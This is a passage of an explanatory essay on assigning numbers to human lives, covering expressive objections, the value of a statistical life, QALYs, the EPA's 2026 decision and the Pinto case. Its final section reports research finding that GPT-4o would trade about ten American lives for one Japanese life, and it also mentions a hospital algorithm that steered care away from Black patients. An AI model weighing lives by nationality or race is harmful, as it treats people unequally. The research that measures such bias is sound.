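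The second premise is that such codes can do harm. Brennan and Jaworski observe that a culture that sees life insurance as a wish to profit from death leaves orphans to depend on charity, and one that sees anaesthesia as contempt for God's will leaves patients in pain. They also imagine that, by some freak of physics, an infant died every time someone said "I respect you as an end in yourself!" Everyone would then have to find another way to say it. They conclude that when nobody has any other objection to a practice, the code that condemns it should be judged by the code's consequences. On their view, people should revise a harmful code, and if they can't, an individual may justifiably ignore it.

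Life insurance is the closest of these examples to the disputed numbers, since a policy attaches a sum of money to a named person's death. Few people now find that insulting, which suggests that reactions to other figures could soften too. But a county office can't change people's reactions by Tuesday's press conference, and in the meantime those who hear contempt in its figures may stop answering its calls.

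The argument also applies only when no other objection remains. According to the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *Markets without Limits*, Brennan and Jaworski accept that governments may regulate a market to prevent exploitation or protect third parties. Complaints about putting numbers on deaths often consist mostly of those other objections.

Several philosophers have replied that the argument misses what critics object to. Layman (2016), in *Expressive Objections to Markets*, grants that mere symbols matter less than benefits, but argues that an act can embody disrespect without symbolising it. A cruel joke at a mother's expense would be disrespectful even in a culture where cruelty to mothers symbolised noble independence. Layman applies this to the Policy Analysis Market, a US government proposal under which people could have bet on when and where terrorists would strike.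 Its prices would have amounted to forecasts. Critics found it ugly to hold a financial stake in strangers' deaths. Layman argues that if the critics were right, a change in public taste would not answer their objection, but leaves open the moral question of whether they were right.

Sparks, in *Can't Buy Me Love*, argues that part of what a purchase expresses does not depend on convention, because buying one thing when another was available shows a preference for it. A politician who keeps buying votes shows something about how much the voters' real approval matters to her. This argument applies more readily to decisions than to figures. A county that could afford both sandbags and a new car park but built only the car park has shown a preference, whatever its officials said publicly.

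Jonker (2019), in *The Meaning of a Market and the Meaning of “Meaning”*, offers the most useful reply for handling complaints. Smoke on the horizon can mean that there is a fire, because fires cause smoke, or that war begins tomorrow, because two armies have agreed on the signal. The armies could choose a different signal, but people can't change the fact that fires cause smoke. Jonker argues that critics of markets face a dilemma. If a market's bad meaning is only a convention, people can revise it, as Brennan and Jaworski say. If the market is instead a sign of something bad, the real objection is to that bad thing.

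Many complaints about numbers are stronger when we ask whether they point to a real harm. Patients who call their low scores an insult may be pointing to evidence that the hospital has spent less on people like them, though "insult" is the wrong word for it. Telling them to be less sensitive would leave any such harm in place. David Dick argues similarly in *Impure Semiotic Objections to Markets* that the most compelling objections are to messages that cause or amount to some further wrong.

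Sunstein (1996), in *On the Expressive Function of Law*, takes a middle position. He argues that legal statements can change what people think is acceptable, which is a good reason to make them, but that lawmakers should not enact ones with bad consequences, however noble they seem. This seems about right for figures on human deaths too, provided that effects on a person's standing as an equal count as consequences.

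### Hiding the choice, or handing it to a machine

Another argument for keeping such numbers out of sight has little to do with feelings. In *Tragic Choices* (1978), Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt held that societies protect their values by hiding how they allocate life. A country that believes life is beyond price but can't treat everyone keeps that belief by rationing care through procedures that don't look like rationing. An explicit number makes the rationing obvious. The problem grows with progress because, according to Kirkus Reviews' summary of the book, societies that get better at producing new goods should expect more scarcity. For example, each new machine that can keep some patients alive creates a queue for it.

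Governments still behave this way. Few admitted to triage during the Covid-19 pandemic, for fear of being blamed for shortages, though doctors in many countries had to decide who got a ventilator. But concealment protects bad allocations as well as shared values. If nobody states the rule, the patients who lose by it can't object, and a reporter can't check whether they are disproportionately poor. The argument for concealment is strongest when the choices are already fair, but outsiders can't tell whether they are without seeing the numbers.

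Susienka argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) that an AI system can make a correct decision and still fail the person it affects. Susienka draws on the philosopher Stephen Darwall's idea of recognition respect, the regard due to someone simply as a person, whatever their merits, and holds that giving this respect requires somebody to "bear the moral weight". When an insurer denies cover for a life-saving treatment, for example, someone who grasps what that means for this patient should make the decision and tell the patient. Susienka would recognise a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and leave the public to debate which ones.

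German constitutional law has a similar idea, the "object formula", under which the state may not make a human being a mere object of its action. In 1969 the Federal Constitutional Court said that compulsorily cataloguing someone's whole personality would violate this rule. Orwat (2024) applies the formula to automated scoring in *Algorithmic Discrimination From the Perspective of Human Dignity*, and worries that many scores involve no examination of the individual.

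Neither argument is an objection to the number itself. If a doctor reads a mortality prediction, questions it and takes responsibility for it, a person still bears the weight. The danger is that the doctor stops questioning it. Susienka's example is COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. Its makers did not intend it as a stand-alone tool, but courts have often used it as one. The view faces a harder problem if a program saves more patients than doctors do. Insisting on a human decision would then lead to more deaths, and respect for the patients who would have lived presumably counts as well.

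### A test in five steps

Officials can turn these arguments into a series of questions, first about meaning and then about loss. Meaning comes first because, if Anderson and Pildes are right, a contemptuous reason is ruled out before anyone weighs its results.

1. What would a reasonable reader conclude from the number? The reader to imagine has seen the whole statement and knows the local history, and is neither the official who wrote it nor the angriest person at the meeting. If that reader would conclude that the office regards some people as expendable, the complaint points to an expressive harm, even if nobody intended one. If only someone who missed the words "if nobody leaves" would think so, the fault is probably in the wording.

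2. Does it rank people, or only describe their risk? A ranking needs a defence of the rule behind it, and somebody to stand by that rule. A description can also rank people covertly, through whom it omits or what it uses as a stand-in. The hospital algorithm that measured illness by cost looked like a description.

3. What would people decide without it? The comparison is with what they would really do, which may be to follow a hunch or help whoever shouts loudest. *Ethical Dilemmas in Covid-19 Medical Care* puts the question in its hardest form, asking whether an open but ethically problematic triage protocol is better than none.

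4. Who loses? The losers may include people who have not complained, and a group that loses a little every year may have a stronger grievance than one that loses once.

5. Could other wording remove the insult at little cost? If so, the office should change it, and refusing to would itself show some disregard. But if the figure offends because it is evidence of neglect, the remedy is to end the neglect. Wording that hides the basis of a decision doesn't pass either.

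Suppose the river county has $10 million and must choose between two programmes, each costing the full amount. Sirens and buses for the lowest district would prevent ten expected deaths over the next twenty years. A new bridge for the villages upstream would prevent two. A draft report gives these figures and calls the bridge "poor value". A woman from one of the villages writes in to say that the county has declared her neighbours not worth saving.

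A reasonable reader would see two programmes competing for one budget, but might well wince at "poor value" beside two deaths. The report counts upstream and downstream deaths equally, so it ranks the programmes without treating some people's lives as worth more than others'.

To see what the county would lose by withdrawing the figures, suppose its board knows nothing else about the programmes and is equally likely to choose either.

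- Choosing blindly prevents, on average, ½ × 10 + ½ × 2 = 6 deaths.
- Choosing with the figures prevents 10.
- Refusing the figures therefore costs 4 expected lives.

The villagers do lose something when the county uses the figures. If the county had chosen blindly, they would have had a half chance of getting the bridge, worth one expected life, and now they have none. The lowest district goes from five expected lives saved to ten, so after subtracting the villagers' loss there is a net gain of four. The woman is right that the calculation makes her village worse off, but wrong that it counts her neighbours for less. If small villages lose every such contest for decades, the county has a question of fairness to answer that this calculation doesn't address.

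The county can easily fix the wording without changing its choice or hiding the reason for it. It can drop "poor value", explain that the buses come first because more people live in the flood's path, and tell the villages what it will do about the bridge in the meantime.

The figure of four depends on the board otherwise choosing at random, which is rarely true. Let *r* be the chance that it would pick the better programme unaided, and *a* the chance that the estimates point to the better one. The programmes differ by eight deaths, so using the estimates saves an expected 8 × (*a* − *r*) lives. With perfect estimates and a board that would otherwise choose at random, that is 8 × (1 − 0.5) = 4. If experienced staff would choose correctly three times in four, perfect estimates save only two. If the estimates are right just 70% of the time and the same staff defer to them, the result is 8 ×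 (0.70 − 0.75) = −0.4, or 0.4 more expected deaths. Someone who defends a number by the good it does should give the public some evidence about *a*.

Nobody will write to the county about the four, because they are statistical lives. If the county withdraws its report and builds the bridge, the deaths in the lowest district will seem to be due only to a flood. Officials can see who complained about a published figure and when, but the harm from not having the figure is spread over twenty years and many families. Officials who respond only to complaints will therefore tend to withdraw too many numbers.

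The county could also produce the figures without reading them out. The board could use them, and the press release could explain the choice in words. That would still save the four lives and spare some feelings, provided that anyone who wants to check the estimates can get them.

### Harm that nobody complains about

Numbers can also cause harm without offending anyone. In *Does counting change what counts?*, Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024) ran 21 experiments with more than 23,000 participants and found that people tend to favour whichever option looks better on the feature given as a number. They call this quantification fixation.

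In one experiment, 1,000 people chose between a cheaper hotel and a more expensive one with a better rating. Half saw the ratings as numbers and the prices as a row of cash symbols. The other half saw the prices as numbers and the ratings as stars. Everyone knew the possible range of prices and ratings, so the symbols conveyed roughly the same information as the digits. Among people who saw numerical ratings, 51.6% chose the better-rated hotel, compared with 33.0% of those who saw numerical prices.

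The effect also appeared in choices between job candidates and between public works projects, and in decisions with real money at stake, including charitable donations. In an experiment on promoting an employee, putting only one feature in numbers shifted choices, compared with putting both in words or both in numbers. Chang and colleagues' explanation is that numbers are easier to compare, and the effect weakened when the numbers were harder to process. They also considered whether people take a number as a hint that a feature is important, but a restaurant version of the experiment gave evidence against this. In that version, 72.4% of people who saw the cost as a number called cost the more important feature, compared with 76.4% of those who saw the travelling time as a number. The effect was stronger among people who felt comfortable with numbers, but actual skill with numbers made no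 difference, so a committee of confident analysts may be more susceptible to it than a jury.

None of the main experiments concerned deaths, so applying them to a county board is an inference, but it is an uncomfortable one for both sides of the argument about numbers. A board that sees deaths as figures and the break-up of an old neighbourhood described in words will probably give the neighbourhood too little weight. The deaths are likely to be underweighted in the same way if the board refuses, out of respect, to put a figure on them while the budget is still in dollars. RAND made an extreme version of that mistake when it gave the aircrews zero weight. The experiments suggest presenting the main considerations in the same form, all in numbers or all in words, although some things, such as a community's attachment to a place, are hard to express in either.

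Complaints are especially likely to miss a harm when the number comes from software. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, reports eight studies of sex discrimination in hiring. They based the first study's scenario on a screening tool that Amazon built and scrapped, which marked down CVs containing phrases such as "women's chess club captain". Participants read that either a human recruiter or an algorithm had rated applicants from one to five stars in a way that disadvantaged women. The samples across the studies included American online volunteers, a broadly representative British sample and employees of Norwegian technology firms. People were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a human did, and they were less likely to hold the company responsible or legally liable.

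Bigman and colleagues call this the algorithmic outrage deficit. They attribute it to people's doubt that a program can have prejudiced motives. Companies also got less credit when an algorithm reduced inequality than when employees did. The deficit is compatible with the earlier work in which people disliked machines making moral decisions at all. People may object to a hospital using a computer for triage, but still be less angry if the computer discriminates against a group than if staff did.

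The studies concern hiring, and people may react more strongly when discrimination causes deaths. But researchers, not angry patients, found the bias in the hospital algorithm, so an office that uses software to score people should compare outcomes between groups itself instead of waiting for complaints.

The table sorts cases by whether anyone takes offence and whether anyone suffers a harm, either expressive or material. An office receives complaints only about cases in the top row, where someone has taken offence.

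| | Someone suffers a harm | No one suffers a harm |
|---|---|---|
| **People take offence** | RAND's plan counted aircrews' lives as zero, and following it would have cost many of them. Change the decision or the method, because an apology for the wording would leave the harm in place. | The neighbour by the river resents a sound forecast that the county used to send buses. Keep the number, state its conditions and explain its use. |
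| **No one takes offence** | The hospital algorithm directs care away from Black patients, or a planner leaves out the jail. Look for these cases by checking omissions, stand-in measures and results for each group. | A sound forecast prompts an evacuation and residents take it as a warning. Publish it, and keep checking its accuracy. |

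## Putting a money value on preventing deaths

The river county could choose between its buses and its bridge by counting deaths, because each programme cost $10 million. The levee is a harder decision because the engineer has no rival project to compare it with, so somebody has to decide how high a price is too high. US agencies have made that decision for decades using the value of a statistical life (VSL). People have long found the figure offensive, but when the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped using it for two common air pollutants in January 2026, critics accused the agency of treating lives as worthless.

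### Where $11.7 million comes from

If 100,000 people would pay an average of $117 each to lower their risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000, the group could expect one fewer death and would pay $11.7 million in total. That total is the value of a statistical life (VSL). In general, if people would pay *w* dollars to cut their risk by a small amount *p*, the VSL is *w*/*p*, which here is $117 ÷ 0.00001. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) gives $11.7 million as the EPA's figure before the January decision.

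US agencies multiply the number of deaths a safety rule should prevent by the value of a statistical life, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize "Statistical Lives" Expected to Be Saved By Regulations*. At $11.7 million per death, a $90 million levee that would prevent ten deaths over its lifetime has a benefit of $117 million, which exceeds its cost. If it would prevent only seven, the benefit is $81.9 million, and the levee would need other benefits, such as protecting houses from flooding, to justify its cost.

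The figure applies only to small risks, not to saving a particular person from certain death. According to the EPA's page *Mortality Risk Valuation*, its rules typically change a person's yearly risk of death by 1 in 1,000 at most. If we applied the same rate to a 1-in-10 risk, each person would have to pay $1.17 million, which few households have. People may also disagree about the amount, since the average would be $117 if half the group would pay $34 and the other half $200.

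Most of the evidence comes from wages. If two jobs are alike except that one kills an extra 1 in 10,000 workers a year and pays $900 more, its workers accept $900 for that risk, which implies a VSL of $900 ÷ 0.0001 = $9 million. The EPA's guidance for analysts, *Mortality Risk Valuation Estimates* (2024), lists 26 studies from 1974 to 1991, of which 21 used labour markets and five asked people directly what they would pay. Results ranged from $1.34 million to $30.23 million. The EPA fitted a curve to all 26 and got an average of $10.7 million in 2022 dollars. Inflation since then is enough to explain the difference from $11.7 million. An office that publishes such a figure to three digits should also publish the range of results behind it.

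### Objections to the figure

A rich man might pay $1,000 for the same gain in safety for which a cleaner could pay only $20. A value built from such payments seems to count his life fifty times as much as hers. The EPA avoids this by applying one average to everybody in the United States, whatever their age or income. Its science advisers accept a higher value for future years in which the whole country will be richer, but not different values for rich and poor people alive at the same time. In one estimate the EPA has used, a 1% rise in income makes people willing to pay 0.4% more for safety, so a 20% rise in incomes would lift the VSL from $11.7 million to about $12.6 million.

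Using a single value for everyone doesn't settle who should pay. Suppose a rule adds $100 to each resident's water bill and cuts each resident's yearly risk of death by 1 in 100,000. The rule passes because people would pay $117 on average for that reduction. But a poor resident who would have paid only $40 is $60 worse off by her own valuation. Economists answer that the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, though the EPA notes that this test ignores how gains and losses are distributed. If she never receives any compensation, her complaint still stands, and a lower water rate for poor households would address it.

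Wage studies also assume that workers knew the danger and chose it. The Center for Progressive Reform's *As the VSL Turns*, a critical commentary, points out that the studies tend to cover only male-dominated blue-collar jobs. A roofer with no other offers may take a dangerous job without thinking the extra pay fair, and a child who breathes soot from a power plant has not agreed to the risk. The EPA concedes that risks at work are generally more voluntary than risks from pollution, but finds no consensus on how much this changes the value of preventing a death, or in which direction.

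Economists have a partial answer in the five studies that asked people directly. These gave values between $2.69 million and $8.51 million, all below the EPA's average, so there is no sign that roofers' bad bargains lowered the average. Economists can also reply that a levee protects the family behind it whether or not a roofer got a fair wage in 1978. The objection is still strong when someone uses the VSL to justify exposing people to a new danger that brings them no benefit. In that case, whether anyone may impose the danger on them matters more than what they would pay to avoid it.

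Other critics think that money and lives have no common measure, so any exchange rate between them is a mistake. Defenders of the VSL reply that people trade money against small risks whenever they decide whether to buy a smoke detector. Refusing to name a rate doesn't avoid the trade either, because a county that turns down the $90 million levee has implicitly decided that preventing ten deaths is worth less than $9 million each. This reply shows that officials can't avoid the comparison, but not that it settles what they should do. Unlike someone buying a smoke detector for herself, a county spends some residents' money on other residents' safety. The EPA itself lists ethical concerns and the law among the other things policy-makers should weigh.

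The EPA once tried to remove the offence by changing the term. *After cutting value of life, EPA ditching the term* (Borenstein, 2011) reported a proposal to use "value of mortality risk" instead, measured in dollars per one-in-a-million chance of death, so that $11.7 million would become $11.70. Al McGartland, the agency's chief environmental economist, said that with the new term "we're not putting a value on a human life". The economist Frank Ackerman, a critic of such valuations, answered that it would mean the same thing and "no one will be fooled for long". The agency's science advisers found the new term clunky, and the 2024 guidance still uses the old one.

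Both men had a point. The new unit describes what people are paying for and would prevent a public misunderstanding, but it could not satisfy anyone who understood the old figure and objected to how the agency used it.

### Rich and poor countries

If the VSL reflects what people would pay, it is lower in poor countries. In 1995 economists writing for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, used such values to add up the damage from global warming. The journalist Fred Pearce (1995) reported in *Global row over value of human life* that their chapter valued a life at $1.5 million in the richest countries and $100,000 in poorer ones. At a meeting in Geneva, delegates from India, China, Brazil, Cuba and other countries vetoed a summary of the chapter. Kamal Nath, India's environment minister, had already called the calculations "absurd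 and discriminatory". The delegates wanted the same value for everybody and preferred the higher one.

David Pearce, an economist at University College London who co-wrote the chapter, refused to revise it and described the dispute as "scientific correctness versus political correctness". He argued that the IPCC had not asked for a common value, that there was no scientific reason to apply the rich countries' value to everyone, and that averaging the values would hardly change the conclusions. He could be right about averaging, as an invented example shows. Suppose that warming kills 10 people in a rich country, where each death is valued at $1 million, and 100 in a poor one, where each is valued at $100,000. The total is $20 million, and it stays the same if all 110 deaths are given their average value of about $182,000.

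| Value per death | Rich country, 10 deaths | Poor country, 100 deaths | Total damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.5 million and $100,000 | $15 million | $10 million | $25 million |
| Average over all 110 deaths (about $227,000) | $2.3 million | $22.7 million | $25 million |
| $1.5 million for everyone | $15 million | $150 million | $165 million |

With separate values, a hundred deaths valued at the lower rate count for less than ten valued at the higher rate. Giving every death the average value removes that insult without changing the total. Giving every death the higher value makes the total more than six times as large, so the delegates were arguing about money as well as respect.

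Aubrey Meyer of the Global Commons Institute, a pressure group, said the economists' method put the damage from a doubling of carbon dioxide at 1.5 to 2% of the world's output, while preventing it would cost more than 2%. Governments could have concluded that letting the warming happen was cheaper. David Pearce denied that the chapter was a case for inaction. Meyer also complained that the economists had assumed poor countries would stay poor, while other IPCC work on future emissions assumed they would grow richer. If they did grow richer, the values placed on deaths there were too low even by the economists' own method.

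In its next assessment, the IPCC accepted much of the delegates' case. In *The Use of Average Damages*, it noted that many analysts find it unacceptable to impose different values for a policy that the international community decides together, and instead use one average VSL for all countries. It cited an estimate of about one million euros for the world average.

A common value has an economic justification too. If people everywhere would give up the same share *k* of their income *Y* for a certain cut in risk, each would pay *kY*. If an analyst then multiplies each person's dollars by *A*/*Y*, where *A* is average income, poorer people's dollars count for more and everyone's payment becomes *kA*. Using one average value therefore treats a dollar as worth ten times as much to someone with a tenth of the income, which the IPCC considered broadly in line with how governments already redistribute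 income.

Lower values are easier to defend when the people who pay are also the people protected. A poor country's health ministry that adopted the American figure would approve road barriers costing $5 million for each death prevented, and might then have no money left for vaccines that prevent deaths far more cheaply. Climate change is different because much of the warming comes from emissions in rich countries. A poor farmer would offer little to escape it for lack of money rather than lack of concern, and asking what the farmer would pay implies that the farmer should pay. The delegates' complaint also applies to language models whose answers rank nationalities, and those rankings aren't even based on a study of what people would pay.

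### Old people and children

In 2002, according to Borenstein, the Bush administration proposed valuing people over 70 at 38% less than younger people. On today's figure, that would mean about $7.3 million instead of $11.7 million. A Federal Register notice (2026) quotes the economists Thomas Kniesner and Kip Viscusi, who date the "senior discount" to the EPA's 2003 analysis of Clear Skies, an air pollution initiative, and put the age cutoff at 65. They say the outcry has led government agencies to avoid devaluing older people's lives ever since.

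The case for a discount is that preventing an old person's death saves fewer years. Analysts can divide the VSL by the number of years the average person has left to get a value for each year. If that number is 40, $11.7 million comes to $292,500 a year, and a woman of 80 with nine years left would count for about $2.6 million. This assumes every year is worth the same to everyone, but someone with only nine years left may be willing to pay a great deal to keep them.

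Studies disagree about how much older people would pay to reduce their risk of death. Some that the EPA reviewed found that the value of a statistical life peaks in middle age, while others found that it rises with age or has no link to it. One found that people aged 70 and over would pay 20% less, but the difference was not statistically significant, so it is weak support for a 38% discount. In its guidance, the EPA recommends against adjusting for age and also notes that many observers object on ethical grounds to protecting some groups less than others.

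Reducing the value for everyone also drew criticism. In 2004 the EPA's air office adopted a lower VSL based on newer reviews of the research. Borenstein describes this as a quiet cut from $7.9 million to $7 million. When the Associated Press uncovered it in 2008, Democrats criticised the agency and comedians ridiculed it, and the old value returned in 2009. There may have been decent evidence for the lower figure, but it was hard to defend because the agency had never put it through its usual scientific review.

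In April 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates goods such as toys and furniture, decided to value preventing a child's death at $26 million, twice the adult figure. It withdrew the guidance in February 2026. The commission wrote in the Federal Register that the evidence came from only four surveys, none about dangerous products. Some were by the same researchers, and they covered groups such as parents in Milan and Orlando. The guidance had not defined a child precisely, and the value would have halved when a person turned 18. The commission also worried that doubling the figure would look like a way to inflate the benefits of rules it already wanted.

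Counting a child double means counting every adult as half a child. That gap is larger than the one in the senior discount, which counted an older person as 62% of a younger one. Yet the objections in the notice are mostly about evidence and the risk of losing in court, with only a passing concern that older people might get less protection. People may accept a bonus for one group more readily than a discount for another, even when the ratios are similar, though this is only a guess from two episodes. An office that plans to present an unequal value as a bonus should still check what it implies for everyone else.

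### Illness and disability

The EPA doesn't adjust the VSL for people's health either. Health economists, who compare treatments, often do adjust for health, using the quality-adjusted life year (QALY). This measure multiplies each year of life by a weight for the person's health in that year, where 1 is full health and 0 is death. To find the weights, researchers may ask members of the public how many of ten years with a condition they would give up to spend the rest in full health. An answer of three years gives the condition a weight of 0.7.

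Suppose a drug would give each of two patients ten more years. One is otherwise healthy and gains ten QALYs. The other uses a wheelchair because of a condition with a weight of 0.7, and gains seven. A health system that pays up to $100,000 per QALY would spend up to $1 million on the first patient and $700,000 on the second. If the drug costs $800,000 per patient, only the first gets it, although it works equally well for both.

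Disability advocates object that this penalises people twice, first with the disability and then with a lower claim to treatment. They also distrust the weights, because people who imagine living with a disability often rate such a life lower than people who live with one. Here the complaint is about a material harm, since the second patient dies ten years sooner than they would have with the drug.

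Defenders of the QALY reply that without quality weights, a treatment that relieves pain but adds no years would score zero. The weights can also help disabled patients, since a treatment that restored the second patient to full health for ten years would add three QALYs. One compromise is to count every added year equally and apply the weights only to improvements in health. The drawback is that ten added years of severe pain then score as highly as ten years in good health.

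US law is largely in line with what the advocates wanted, at least on coverage decisions. In 1992 the federal government rejected Oregon's plan for rationing care under Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, partly because its rankings drew on surveys that undervalued life with a disability. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 bars Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people, from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide what it covers or pays. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 lets Medicare negotiate drug prices, but bars it from treating longer life for elderly, disabled or terminally ill people as worth less than longer life for others.

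A 2024 regulation under Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act goes further and covers hospitals and state programmes that take federal health money. They may not use a tool that places a lower value on extending life because of disability if this denies someone equal access to care. The rule applies to software they buy as well as methods they design. Researchers may still calculate QALYs, and none of these provisions affects the EPA's use of a single VSL. A department can rewrite a regulation without Congress, so anyone with a live case should check the current text.

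### Juries and companies that do the calculation

Officials who publish a VSL risk bad headlines, but a company that uses one may lose more in court. In a notorious case, Ford relied on a cost-benefit analysis when it decided against an $11 safety change to each Pinto car, although it expected that the change could prevent almost two hundred burn deaths.

The economist Kip Viscusi tested how jurors respond to such analyses. He gave almost 500 jury-eligible adults an account of a car accident, varying whether and how the manufacturer had analysed the risk beforehand. Even a sound analysis did not make people less likely to award punitive damages. If the company had followed government practice and used a higher value of life, the award went up. Viscusi attributes the increase to anchoring, in which the large number in the company's files pulled the jurors' own figure upwards.

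If real juries behave in the same way, they create perverse incentives. A company that uses a high value of life will approve more repairs than one that uses a low value. Yet when it turns a repair down, it faces the larger penalty, and its lawyers may advise it to keep no figures at all. The current federal VSL would have supported the Pinto repair, since it values preventing two hundred deaths at about $2.3 billion. Even if the alteration cost $77 today, seven times the original price, that sum would pay for it in some 30 million cars, several times the number of Pintos Ford built.

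Robert MacCoun, replying in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, accepts the experimental results for the sake of argument but disputes Viscusi's interpretation. Viscusi had blamed hindsight bias, the tendency to exaggerate after an event how predictable it was. MacCoun objects that everyone in the experiment knew about the accident, and that Viscusi has no evidence that those who read about a risk analysis thought the accident had been more likely than the others did. The difference was in the company's reason for not spending the money, and jurors may hold a different view of blame from risk analysts.

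MacCoun also doubts Viscusi's remedy, which is to take much of the decision away from juries. At least two studies have found hindsight bias in professional judges. Experiments with invented cases can show that a bias exists but not how large it is in real trials. Groups are also somewhat less prone to hindsight bias than individuals.

MacCoun's account fits the earlier experiment in which participants were angriest at a hospital director who thought long and hard before choosing money over a child. It also fits the ordinary view that knowingly leaving people in danger is worse than failing to notice the danger. But acting on this view gives companies a reason not to look for dangers. Courts could reduce the problem by punishing companies that should have done an analysis but avoided it. *Pricing lives for corporate and governmental risk decisions* proposes that regulators use the VSL when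 they set penalties for safety violations. A company that expected to pay $11.7 million for each death it could have prevented would then have good reason to do an honest calculation.

### The EPA stops counting in dollars

In January 2026 the EPA published new limits on nitrogen oxides from gas turbines. Nitrogen oxides help to form ozone and fine particles (often called soot), which raise the risk of early death. In its economic analysis of the rule, the agency announced that it would stop putting a money value on the benefits of cutting ozone or fine particles (EPA, 2026). It would keep estimating emissions in tons, but would not value the benefits again until it was confident enough in its models.

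The agency argued that its earlier figures had given the public a "false sense of precision". It had often published single estimates where a range would have been more honest. It had also used a national average benefit for each ton of pollution removed, although a ton released beside a city harms more people than one released in a desert. It added that the effect of each further reduction becomes harder to estimate as the air gets cleaner.

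These are reasonable points about forecasting, but forecasters usually handle uncertainty by giving a wider range. Bryan Hubbell, who once led the EPA's work on these estimates, and Alan Krupnick argue in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* (2026) that the agency had published ranges and sensitivity tests for decades, under repeated scientific review. They also point out that the turbine analysis still estimates industry's costs in dollars, with only a few lines on how uncertain those estimates are. Expert panels have consistently found that fine particles cause early deaths, and they support estimating the harm without assuming that any level of exposure is safe.

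In response, The New York Times ran the headline "Trump's E.P.A. Has Put a Value on Human Life: Zero Dollars". The Independent quoted the Stanford economist Marshall Burke as saying the administration was stating "literally, that they put zero value on human life". An agency spokesperson replied, in Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026), that "not monetizing DOES NOT equal not considering or not valuing" health effects. Lee Zeldin, who runs the EPA, wrote that it would still consider lives saved when setting limits, ABC News (2026) reported.

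Burke's "literally" goes too far, because the EPA never entered a zero. *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the Clean Air Act mostly doesn't let the agency set limits by weighing costs against the money value of better health. Turbine limits depend on what the best proven technology can achieve at a reasonable cost. In 2001 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency may not consider cost at all when it sets national air quality standards. Presidential orders require the cost-benefit analysis, but courts do not enforce them. Jeff Holmstead, who ran the EPA's air office under George W. Bush, told Axios that the dollar figures had mostly helped win support for rules, and that he expected no rule to come out differently without them.

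But leaving something out of a dollar total has the same effect as valuing it at zero, as happened when RAND left the aircrews out of its bombing study. The agency reported that the turbine rule would save industry between $33.8 million and $87 million over eight years. It also reported that nitrogen oxide emissions would be between 15 and 296 tons lower in 2032, but it described the resulting health effects only in words. According to E&E News' *Greens take EPA to court over new gas plant standards*, the Biden administration's draft would have cut almost 2,700 tons that year. A reader can't tell from the analysis whether the stricter draft would have been worth its cost. Quantification fixation is a risk here too, because only industry's savings had a dollar figure.

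The EPA left out both the money value of preventing deaths and a forecast of how many deaths the rule would prevent or cause. Forecasting deaths doesn't require putting a price on life, so an agency that objected only to pricing life could have published the forecast without the dollar figure. The EPA's stated doubts were mainly about forecasting deaths from pollution, and dropping the VSL alone would not have addressed them. Critics who accused the agency of valuing life at zero were partly complaining about the missing forecast.

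Political views on these valuations have also reversed. In the 1980s, supporters of regulation were among those who objected to putting a money value on health, and the Reagan administration's critics accused it of cheapening life. Arnold & Porter notes that progressives now cite the enormous dollar benefits of clean air rules, while conservatives question the calculations. Those benefits are mostly the VSL multiplied by the number of deaths prevented. In 2024, the EPA estimated that a tighter limit on fine particles would prevent up to 4,500 early deaths in 2032, with health benefits worth up to $46 billion and compliance costs of $590 million. The same figure can seem insulting or indispensable depending on which policy it supports, so public anger for or against it is weak evidence of whether an agency should use it.

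In March, six health and environmental groups asked a federal appeals court in Washington to review the rule, and the oil and gas industry brought its own challenge, according to Bloomberg Law's *Environmental Groups, Fossil Fuel Sector Challenge EPA Air Rule* (2026). The groups object to both the weak limits and the missing benefits, as NRDC's *Lawsuit Challenges New EPA Air Pollution Standards that Discount Human Life* explains. The American Lung Association's *Mercury and Air Toxics Update Repeal Petition for Reconsideration* makes the same complaint about a separate rule on mercury.

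Outside researchers have begun to estimate the missing figures for other rules. In November 2026, Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, which Hubbell co-wrote, estimated that finished and proposed rollbacks of vehicle and power plant standards would cause 95,000 early deaths between 2032 and 2050. For the power plant rollback, it estimated that the lost health benefits alone would be more than double the savings the EPA had claimed. The paper uses the kind of modelling that the EPA says it no longer trusts, and was written by critics of the agency's decision. But with no official figure, the public has only this estimate to rely on.

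An agency that doubts the dollar value it puts on preventing a death could publish a range of expected deaths beside the costs and let readers apply their own values. Someone who would spend up to $5 million to prevent a death and someone who would spend up to $11.7 million could then debate the rule using the same estimates of deaths.

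## Checking how language models weigh lives against each other

Nobody writes down how a language model weighs one group's lives against another's, and even its developer may not know. Researchers have to infer the weights from the model's choices, much as economists infer the VSL from wages. In the best-known attempt, *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) concluded that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

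### From choices to an exchange rate

Mazeika and colleagues showed a model short descriptions of two outcomes at a time and asked, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The model had to answer "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the options because some models tend to choose a particular letter. This gave them the percentage of times the model chose each outcome over the other. They asked about only some of the possible pairs, concentrating on outcomes that seemed close in value.

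Next they gave each outcome a utility, a score that is higher the more often the model chooses that outcome. Each score has an average and a spread, because a model doesn't always give the same answer. A computer adjusted the scores until they reproduced the recorded percentages as closely as possible. In an invented example, saving one person from country A has an average utility of 1.0 and saving one from country B has 0.6, each with a spread (standard deviation) of 0.5. The gap is 0.4 and the combined spread is √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.71. The method assumes a bell curve, so it predicts that the model will choose the person from A about seven times in ten.

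To compare different numbers of people, the researchers fitted a curve for each group:

*u* = *a* + *b* ln *N*

Here *N* is the number of lives, *a* is the utility of saving one person, and *b* measures how fast utility rises with *N*. Because the curve is logarithmic, going from one life to ten adds as much utility as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

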